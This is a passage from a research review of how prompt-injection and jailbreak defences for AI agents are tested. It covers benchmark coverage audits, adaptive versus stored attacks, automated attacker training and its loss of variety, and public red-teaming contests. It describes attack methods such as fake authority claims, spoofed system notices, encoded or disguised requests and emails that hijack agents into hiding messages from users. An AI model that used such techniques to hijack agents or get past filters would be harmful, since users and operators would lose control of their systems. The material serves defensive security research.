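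Another risk is that the catalogue omits any kind of attack that Gemini failed to detect. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks, and it assigned the same row in 94.5% of cases and the same cell in 80.5%. This is a useful check on the sorting, but it covered only attacks that Gemini had already found. The main evidence that Gemini found most attacks is the expert's reading of 13 papers.

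The audit also covers only six benchmarks, all public. *A Survey on Agentic Security* counted 124 benchmarks and datasets in the literature it reviewed, of which 93 appeared in only one paper. Some of these, or companies' private tests, may cover cells that the six leave empty. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result a lower bound on the gap in public testing. For testing as a whole, however, the result is an upper bound on the gap, because extra tests could only fill more cells.

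The hardest objection to answer is that the papers show what researchers publish rather than what attackers do. About 84% of the mentions concern safety bypass. Iyer and colleagues reply that counting cells stops popular topics from dominating the result. But giving all 24 cells equal weight is also a guess.

### Other audits

Other coverage figures use different lists. *ADR* (2026) presents a benchmark that represents all 17 techniques in its threat framework. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports that its tests represent 11 of 25 threat categories from OWASP and part of three more. Because the lists differ, the first benchmark's 100% and the second's 44% don't show that the first tests more kinds of attack. In the second paper, a category also counts as represented even if the tests miss many of its variants.

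A high coverage figure may measure advice rather than testing. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) checks 16 security frameworks against a list of 193 threats to AI agents. OWASP's guidance for agents ranked first, with at least moderate advice on 65.3% of the threats and direct, specific advice on 14.5%, but a developer could follow all of it without testing any attacks.

*The Devil is in the Context*, by researchers at Microsoft and two universities, has the most detailed audit of prompt injection benchmarks. It classifies the attacks in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, along nine dimensions with two possible values each, then checks which pairs of values occur together in the same attack. For example, an attack might be hidden from the user and also wait for a condition before acting. Of the 144 possible pairs, 19 (13%) never occur. Among the 36 pairs that combine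 two of the rarer values, 15 (42%) never occur.

Covering 87% of pairs is weak evidence of broad testing. In principle, six well-chosen attacks could include all 144 pairs while testing only six of the 512 complete combinations. A benchmark's size is also a poor guide to its breadth. One of the nine benchmarks contains 208,095 attack samples from a public contest, but they all belong to four scenarios.

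The researchers also tested whether the gaps matter. They took 40 AgentDojo cases that had all failed against GPT-5.6 Luna and had another model rewrite them with an uncommon combination of properties. The new attacks depended on a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only the content of an answer or action. Seven of the 40 (17.5%) succeeded, revealing a weakness that the original results gave no sign of. The sample is small, and some of the rewritten attacks may have had easier goals than the originals.

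Some gaps are closing. In April 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* found that none of ten agent-security benchmarks tested attacks that continue across sessions or lie dormant. By November, *The Devil is in the Context* could include two benchmarks for attacks on an agent's long-term memory. In one of them, Trojan Hippo, the planted instruction does nothing until the user raises a related subject in a later session.

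## Experiments that compare known attacks with adapted and new ones

The audits show which attacks the benchmarks leave out, but not how much those omissions matter. To find out, researchers can keep the target the same and change only the attacks. Several teams have done this with known and adapted attacks, and most found that the adapted ones succeed far more often. There is much less evidence on what new categories would add.

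### The CAISI hijacking test

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes a test of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model resisted the published attacks in AgentDojo much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for it. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest published attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack hijacked it 81% of the time.

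The new attacks worked on tasks the team had held back, so their success wasn't limited to the tasks they were written for. They also succeeded in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the setting. The team did not test whether the attacks transfer to other models.

In a separate test of five malicious tasks, CAISI tried each attack 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had been equally likely to succeed, the rate would have come close to 100%, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so the average doesn't show which kinds of damage are likely.

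### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a much larger comparison covering 12 defences, appeared in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that screen text separately, and two use a hidden check to detect whether an injection has changed the model's behaviour. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported success rates near zero for stored attacks or weak automated ones.

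The researchers attacked each defence by repeatedly proposing attacks, scoring the results and revising the best candidates. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. The table shows results for the defences they tested on AgentDojo with two commercial models. The adaptive attacker was a program that could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
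|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer who added any of these defences to that model could have reported a 0% success rate without learning whether the defence had any effect. The adaptive attack revealed differences of more than 30 percentage points. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that defences based on prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model. That seems too strong for Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, where the adaptive attack's success rate fell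 from 75% to 47%, although the researchers warn that results vary a lot between runs of the search.

The stored attack is a single template, while the adaptive attacker could try hundreds of versions and needed only one to work. Some of the gap may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from adaptation. Trying several hundred different known attacks, and counting a success if any one of them works, would separate the two effects.

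Tests of the MELON defence on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, give a cleaner comparison. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew fully how it worked. Tailoring the attack therefore helped, but a general search defeated MELON in most scenarios without it.

The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In every scenario, including those where the stored attack failed, at least one contestant succeeded. Individual submissions often had little chance of working, however. When MELON protected a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, 0.4% of submissions succeeded. In 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the best individual contestant who attempted them all succeeded in 75%.

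### Repeats on other models

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap. They tested seven of the same 12 defences on two small open-weight models, using six automated adaptive attacks. For each defence, they compared the most successful stored attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across the defences was 21.7% for stored attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

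Even these figures may overstate the gap. To save money, He and colleagues ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they describe as a vulnerable subset, but ran the stored attacks on all 420. Their attackers may also have been weaker than the earlier study's attackers, who included people.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind directly tested how much the attacker's ability matters. They report that stored attacks stopped working on frontier models around mid-2025. Attacks saved from a Gray Swan contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The team therefore had groups of AI agents develop new injections for 100 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if the target used a tool unrelated to its user's request, with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted.

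The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 queries.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Argon succeeded against another copy of itself in 34% of scenarios when allowed up to 320 queries. An evaluator who used only the weaker attackers would have reported that Argon resisted every attack, even though those attackers adapted to each reply. Readers therefore learn little from a label such as "adaptive" unless the evaluator also describes the attacker and its query budget.

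Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% with the defences outside the model switched off. They also used goals that were not necessarily harmful, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. This setup isolates whether the model confuses data with instructions, but a model that takes a harmless action might refuse a dangerous one. The 34% therefore doesn't estimate how often thieves would succeed against Google's products.

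Known attacks can work as well as adapted ones on a weaker target. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request, but a public jailbreak for its predecessor took about 15 minutes of work and succeeded every time. Two further attacks, one claiming special authorisation and the other inserting the beginning of a compliant reply, took about 45 and 150 minutes and succeeded 99.6% of the time. Adapting these known attacks could hardly have raised their success rates. Adaptation probably helps most against models whose developers have blocked the known attacks without fixing the weaknesses behind them.

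### Whether the attacks were new in kind

These experiments mainly compare known attacks with adapted ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that existing ideas were enough when applied carefully. Its automated search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and imitation system logs. The paper reports no completely new strategy, but this is an impression at a glance rather than a systematic classification, so it may have missed something. CAISI calls its attacks novel but doesn't explain how they worked, so the rise from 11% to 81% could have come from a known trick in better wording, a new mechanism or both. Every weakness that FAR.AI found for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* belonged to a known class of attack, as one would expect from a search that recombined known techniques.

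Most of the targets were also too weak to show what new categories could add. If adapted attacks already succeed in 99% of scenarios, a new category can raise that figure by at most one percentage point. Stronger targets would be more informative. Gemini 4 Argon still resisted in 66 of 100 scenarios, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a serious search through the listed mechanisms failed against one of these models, and an attack using an unlisted mechanism then succeeded, that would be good evidence that new categories matter.

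Kurakin and colleagues addressed this question more directly by varying what their attackers knew at the start. All the attackers targeted Gemini 3.8 Flash, and some received a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. With 150 queries per scenario, the library raised the success rate of a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker from 9% to 27%. It made almost no difference for another attacker, Argon, which succeeded in 65% of scenarios without the library and 66% with it. When Argon started with an empty library but could add successful strategies as it went, it succeeded in 95% of scenarios.

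The stronger attacker evidently didn't need a supplied catalogue of known attacks, and it benefited greatly from a memory of its own successes. But the team does not report whether any of the strategies Argon added were absent from the published literature, so the experiment does not show that it went beyond known attacks. Argon may have reinvented them or reproduced them from its training.

### Attacks that appeared after a cut-off date

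Researchers can also freeze a defence and test it on attacks that appeared later. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with a filter that screens messages before they reach a chatbot. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023 and trained the filter on the first month. The share of later jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

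The jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the filter to stay effective when it was retrained every week on its own classifications. With the filter set to block only 0.1% of harmless messages, weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. A separate method, which checked whether a suspicious prompt could make a model answer other harmful questions, was better at detecting some attacks unlike those in the training data.

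This is useful evidence about gradual change but weak evidence about new categories, because a jailbreak from December may use the same mechanism as one from February. Piet and colleagues also studied only single messages written by people who were not trying to get past the filter. An attacker who could test messages against the filter would probably have found its weaknesses much sooner.

A more recent test comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) used threats that emerged in customer traffic between April and June 2026 to test the filter the company had deployed on 30 March. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a filter misses attacks or blocks harmless messages. The filter scored 77 to 94 on general safety benchmarks, but 58 to 84 on test sets for three jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests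 in classical Chinese, role play, and disguising requests as mathematics.

The low scores are partly a result of the team, which includes Sangfor employees, choosing threats that had caused the filter trouble. "New" also meant new to this filter. Role play, for example, is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques. The filter caught 97% of role-play attacks, but the problem was that it also blocked 67% of harmless role play.

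The mathematical disguise provides better evidence about new mechanisms, because Ming and colleagues kept testing it while they retrained the filter on other threats. The score started at 58 and had reached only 69 after five rounds of updates, including training on classical Chinese and role play. It rose to 97 once the team added examples of mathematical disguises. Training on two kinds of disguise had apparently done little to prepare the filter for a third. This supports testing each mechanism separately, even when several seem to belong under one heading, such as obfuscation.

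Other researchers simulate new attacks by withholding some types of attack from a filter's training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a filter scored 100% when the researchers split the data at random, but this score hid its limits on types of attack it had not seen. About 70% of the test items in the random split began with the same 50 characters as a training item. By contrast, the filter in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families withheld from training. However, all of these attacks were attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions, and the researchers grouped them by the tool or paper they came from, so a withheld family may have used the same mechanism as a family in the training data.

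He and colleagues found that training on generated attacks can help against some unseen attacks but not others. For stored attacks that Qwen3-4B had not been trained on, the training reduced the average success rate from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The generated attacks mostly used two templates, so adding more generated attacks did not make the training much more varied.

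A filter can also miss an attack from its training data when the attack appears in a different form. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 filters for prompt injections, setting each to flag 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark, BIPIA, but 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo. Its training data contained complete examples from BIPIA. It also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside the output of an agent's tools, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those from its training data and 55.8% of the others.

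Earlier exposure to an attack therefore did not help once the surrounding text changed. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) similarly reports that single-message tests did not predict how any of six models would fare in longer conversations. Researchers who take later attacks from a different source may mistake a change of format for a new attack category. To isolate the mechanism, they would need to keep the format, the harmful goal and the attacker's effort the same.

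### Large budgets and layered defences

One objection to the adaptive experiments is that few real attackers have such resources. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* had access to a filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide. But it seldom needed its full query budget. In the AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, excluding scenarios where the search failed. Budgets matter more against stronger models. Argon's success rate against itself rose from 13% to 34% when the query limit increased from 150 to 320, so a developer who could block repeated attempts would make the attack considerably harder.

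Another objection is that real products combine several defences, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* evaluates each one separately. The paper reports that its attacks still got through when filters were combined, but it gives no success rates for those combinations. Kurakin and colleagues ran a small test with Google's outside defences switched on. An attacker built on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. With those defences off, the same attacker had succeeded in 89% of the team's own scenarios within 150 queries. The extra defences probably account for some of the difference, but the tests used different scenarios and query limits.

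*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) gives more direct support for combining defences. Of the defences it compares, the one that checked both the prompt and the reply had the lowest attack success rate on two models, against fixed and adaptive attackers alike. The lower rate did not come from refusing more often.

The choice of layers still depends on which attacks an evaluator tests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested two automated attacks against a separate guard model and a prompt that encouraged refusals. One attack succeeded 3% of the time against the guard and 75% against the prompt, while the other succeeded 19% of the time against the guard and 7% against the prompt. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could keep the wrong layer. The reversal may not come entirely from the kind of attack,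 because one method used a median of 720 candidate attacks per request and the other used 24.

Defences that do not rely on the model's judgment may resist adaptive attacks better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from chatbots under nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the surrounding application checked each reply before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is strong evidence for this task, but an ordinary program can detect a known secret much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice.

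Some agents plan their actions before reading any outside data, so an instruction in an email can't change the plan. *The Attacker Moves Second* leaves out these designs, including CaMeL, because the paper's attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read an email before it can know what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) still listed as unknown whether defences that control an agent's actions would withstand a strong adaptive attacker.

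## Automated attack search and the variety of what it finds

Programs wrote many of the adaptive attacks in these experiments. A program can try thousands of attacks in the time a person needs for a few, but its attacks may all be alike. If the first email that fools the office assistant claims a manager's authority, the program may write a thousand more emails that do the same and never try a fake system notice. Several teams have measured this tendency or tried to counteract it.

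### How a program searches for attacks

An automated search repeatedly proposes an attack, tests it on a target, scores the result and revises the attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a search of this kind against the agent in the company's web browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. The attacker, itself a language model, sends a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can repeat this several times before it commits to a final version. Outside attackers have less information because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

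OpenAI also trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Many teams use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, a judge scores them, and the training program compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score of the attack − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

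Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative one less likely. Suppose the attacker writes 16 emails to the office assistant and four succeed, all by claiming a manager's authority. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The next group will probably contain more authority claims. A fake system notice that works one time in ten may well have failed on its only try, which would make the attacker less likely to use it again.

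This calculation does not reward a success for differing from the others. If all 16 emails eventually succeed by claiming authority, every advantage is zero, and the scores do not push the attacker toward other tactics.

### Loss of variety in training

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained attacker models with GRPO at Microsoft, and these almost always ended up presenting the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The team tried two remedies that keep a model's choice of words more random. They trained three attackers against GPT-4.1, one with each remedy and one with neither, and measured the average distance in meaning between attacks on the same goal.

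Without either remedy, the average distance was 0.30 and the success rate was 84%. One remedy raised the distance to 0.34 but cut the success rate to 73%, and the other changed neither figure noticeably. Even the more varied attacker mostly replaced novels with documentaries, training courses and similar pretexts. The comparison did not include an untrained attacker, so it could not show how much variety the training had removed.

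*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), also from Microsoft, added that baseline. Tava ran the training three times with open-weight models, using Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. In each of the 12 rounds per run, the attacker trained twice, and then the defender trained to refuse attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward depended only on success, and its instructions suggested no strategies.

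After each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 harmful goals that Tava had kept out of training. Another program converted every attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each goal, Tava averaged the distances between all pairs of attacks, and then calculated

retained diversity = average distance for the trained attacker / average distance for the untrained attacker

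A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread. Tava decided in advance to count a run as showing a reduction only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 and the attacker remained effective.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained diversity after round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
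| Retained diversity after round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Retained diversity after round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same after round 12, for attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-try success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-try success after round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after round 12. The success rates come from attacks on the original defender, so they show how much the attacker improved. Variety fell unevenly. Two runs first became more varied, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates, perhaps because an attacker that rarely succeeds has little to repeat. In run 1, variety later rose from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again.

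Because of these fluctuations, stopping at a favourable moment can make a result look firmer than it is. Tava ended the training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three confidence intervals had dropped below 0.75. The final check used some new attacks, but they came from the same attackers and had the same goals.

Attack length also affects the size of the loss of variety. Attacks roughly doubled in length over runs 1 and 3, and longer attacks had tended to be more similar to each other even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was about 30% rather than nearly 40%. All three confidence intervals for this comparison stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the evidence that the attackers lost variety is good, but the evidence that they lost at least a quarter of it is weaker. Length is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because run 2's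 attacks grew by only 16% and became just as similar.

The experiment supports the earlier Microsoft finding with a different defender and a simpler reward. It doesn't show whether training the defender at the same time contributed, because Tava had no comparison run with a fixed defender. The three runs also all used the same 26 goals, so their agreement may not extend to other goals.

The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. Fictional and hypothetical framings accounted for none of the untrained attackers' 20 successes but 63% of the successes in the last three batches of training attacks. Requests to put the forbidden content into another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 65% of successes to 16%.

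### Measures of variety

Researchers use several measures of variety, which can disagree about the same set of attacks.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Mean distance between pairs of attacks | One mechanism behind varied wording |
| Number of clusters | Group similar attacks and count the groups | Most attacks falling into one group |
| Share of listed categories hit | Categories with at least one finding, divided by all categories on the list | Most findings falling into one category |
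| Gini-Simpson index | One minus the sum of the squared shares of each category | Differences within a category |

The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two findings drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, belong to different categories. Suppose a search finds 100 emails that fool the office assistant, of which 90 claim authority, five imitate system notices and five switch language. The index is

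1 − (0.90² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.185, or about 0.19

If the findings were evenly split among the three categories, the index would be 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.67. Both searches hit all three categories, so the share of listed categories would be 100% for each. The highest possible index for *K* categories is 1 − 1/*K*, so 0.67 is the maximum for a list of three categories but well below the maximum of 0.95 for a list of twenty.

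Two of Tava's runs look similar by one measure of diversity but very different by another. Retained diversity at the last update was 0.64 in run 1 and 0.62 in run 3. In training, one family of attacks, fictional and hypothetical framing, produced 79% of run 1's successes, while run 3's successes were spread mainly over four families, the largest with 32%. Those shares give a Gini-Simpson index of about 0.36 for run 1 and 0.74 for run 3. The comparison is rough because a program assigned the families by similarity of meaning, and nobody checked its labels by hand.

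Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, report a similar disagreement. Their search had to reach most of six kinds of failure, such as data leaks and misuse of tools. When they removed this requirement, the number of findings fell only from 47 to 44 and the diversity score from 0.81 to 0.78, but the search reached two kinds of failure instead of all six. The experiment used one fairly small model, and the six categories were kinds of failure rather than attack mechanisms.

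An attacker can also vary its injection methods while repeatedly causing the same harm. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) therefore calculates the Gini-Simpson index separately for injection methods and for consequences. Across four attacker models, the index for methods stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, while the index for consequences ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. The paper also reports entropy, another measure of evenness, because it gives more weight to rare categories.

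All these measures describe how varied the attacks found by a search are, not what share of existing attacks it found. If a search finds three equally common categories, the index is 0.67 whether the office assistant is vulnerable to three categories or thirty, and the average distance between the known attacks is also the same. The share of listed categories that the search found comes closest to measuring coverage, but it leaves out attacks whose category isn't on the list. Estimating what a search missed requires other evidence, such as how many categories it found only once.

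### Searches that reward variety

One remedy is quality-diversity search. It fills a grid of attack styles and harms like the one Rawat and colleagues describe, and has the same limits. A new attack can replace only the attack already in its cell, so authority claims can't displace an encoded request, however many of them succeed.

Another approach is to train the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its score. If two attacks score 0.8 and 0.4, the attacker should write the first twice as often as the second, whereas an attacker trained only to maximise its score could abandon the second altogether. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, does this by aiming for

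probability of an attack = its score / total score of all possible attacks

Nobody can calculate that total, and errors in estimating it can make training unstable. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing attacks in pairs. The ratio of two attacks' probabilities should equal the ratio of their scores, so the total cancels out.

The team generated 1,024 attacks with each method and grouped the successful ones by meaning. The table shows averages over three trials, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

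| Method | Success rate | Clusters | Successes per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 92% | 3 | About 310 |
| The same with a bonus for novelty | 37% | 4 | About 90 |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 94% | 18 | About 50 |
| Quality-diversity search (Rainbow Teaming) | 66% | 33 | About 20 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 | 1 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 | About 7 |

Stable-GFlowNet found by far the most clusters while succeeding about as often as the attacker trained for success alone. The attacker trained with a novelty bonus did badly on both measures. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker that the team did not retrain for this target, had only about 75 successes. Nearly every one formed its own cluster, so its cluster count was low because it rarely succeeded rather than because it repeated attacks.

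The count of 134 also depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a cluster. The attackers could choose their own harmful subjects, so some clusters may differ in subject rather than mechanism. Tava reduces this problem by comparing only attacks with the same goal. The main attacker and target models in Kwon and colleagues' experiment were also very small, with 1.5 billion parameters each.

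A further test provides better evidence that the extra variety was useful, because its result doesn't depend on how the team defined a cluster. Kwon and colleagues trained copies of the target to refuse the attacks that one method had found, then attacked them with another method. The target trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks still failed against 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's, while the target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's attacks failed against only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's.

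When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a defender against the larger Microsoft attacker, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to behave as if it had no restrictions, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The team suspects that the attacker's narrow range explains the smaller drop, but did not test this by training a defender against more varied attacks.

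*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 attack methods across 20 models and found that methods with more varied attacks don't always succeed more often. Against GPT-5.2, EvoSynth, in which several AI agents develop attacks together, succeeded on 99% of harmful goals, with an average distance of 0.82 between attacks. Mousetrap, which hides a request under layers of disguise, succeeded on 97.5% with an average distance of 0.17. TreeAttack, which explores branching series of rewrites, was among the more varied methods but succeeded on 11%.

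A search that succeeds on nearly every goal may be exploiting only one weakness, and varied attacks can still fail for many different reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend varied methods for discovering weaknesses and narrow ones for testing known weaknesses. This seems sensible for a developer with a limited budget, since one fix might stop a thousand versions of the same attack.

The variety scores in this comparison are rough, however. They measure distances between attacks on different goals, so even a list of plain requests about unrelated subjects could seem varied. Rainbow Teaming scored almost zero, but it succeeded on only 0.5% of goals, which probably means it had only one success and no pair to compare. Another method, HADES, scored 0.60 even though the results list no successes for it against GPT-5.2. The scores are supposed to cover only successful attacks, so at least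 one of the two HADES figures must be wrong or come from different data.

### Whether automated search finds new categories

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that failed. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes another common approach, which randomly combines tactics from large public collections. These combinations may not have been recorded before, but they consist entirely of known tactics.

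OpenAI has more recently reported more promising results. Its automated attacker against the Atlas browser agent found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, and the discovery led to a security update. OpenAI does not say how many strategies were new or how it compared them with older ones. In its published example, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to their chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. The harm is unusual, but planting an instruction in an email is a familiar method of attack.

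OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker trained with far more computing power. In a copy of a public indirect prompt injection test, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. This is strong evidence that GPT-Red is effective, but it doesn't show that its attacks are varied, because an attacker could reach 84% with one mechanism that works in most scenarios.

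An early version of GPT-Red also discovered what OpenAI calls a "novel class" of attacks, Fake Chain-of-Thought, which, judging by the name, imitate the model's own reasoning. Their success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, a released model, but was below 10% against the later GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator using PIAtlas might file them under structural spoofing, alongside fake system notices.

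OpenAI argues that GPT-Red has to find more varied attacks because the defenders keep improving during training. Tava's attackers also faced an improving defender but still became less varied. GPT-Red trained against many defenders in a wide range of scenarios, which may have prevented a similar loss of variety, but OpenAI has not published a measure of how varied its attacks are. GPT-5.6 Sol fails against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Since OpenAI trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, the figure is weak evidence that it can resist attackers that work differently.

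Agents that devise attacks can also test more of a system than a fixed set of scenarios would. The agent that He and colleagues built found weaknesses involving nearly all the tools and environments of the agents it tested. This result measures coverage of a known list of components, but a single attack mechanism could work through many of them.

A fairer test of novelty would use a catalogue of attack categories fixed before the search starts. People who didn't know whether a human or a program had written each attack would then sort the successful ones into those categories and record any that didn't fit. Automatic labels are a poor substitute. Tava's program assigned every successful training attack to one of seven familiar families, so an attack with a new mechanism could have ended up in whichever family had the most similar description. Wei and colleagues count 12 of their 47 findings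 as novel, but their novelty score measures distance from known prompts, so an old technique in unfamiliar wording could qualify.

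## What public competitions and bug bounties find

Automated searches tend to repeat attacks that work. Public competitions seek variety by inviting many people with different backgrounds to attack the same models. They can reach people few companies would think to recruit as red teamers. For example, the best performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

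If one person in a hundred would think of a particular mechanism, a team of five has about a 5% chance of including such a person, and a crowd of 464 has about a 99% chance. The crowd has this advantage only if its members work independently and most of them try hard.

### The 2026 indirect prompt injection contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Gray Swan contest with 41 scenarios and a $40,000 prize pool. In each scenario, an agent has an ordinary task, and the contestant fills in a blank in something the agent will read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. In one scenario, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages, and the contestant controls a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a notice about a contract deadline as read and doesn't mention it to the user.

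Most scenarios have two tests. A program checks whether the agent took the specified harmful action, and a language model judges whether the agent's reply hid it. Contestants can read the agent's reply and revise the attack as often as they like before asking for a verdict.

The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attempts succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, attempts succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13.

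Contestants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked vendors to switch off separate safety filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this kind. That seems right as far as access goes, but the average includes beginners' attempts, so an expert with the same access would probably succeed more often.

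### Transfer between models

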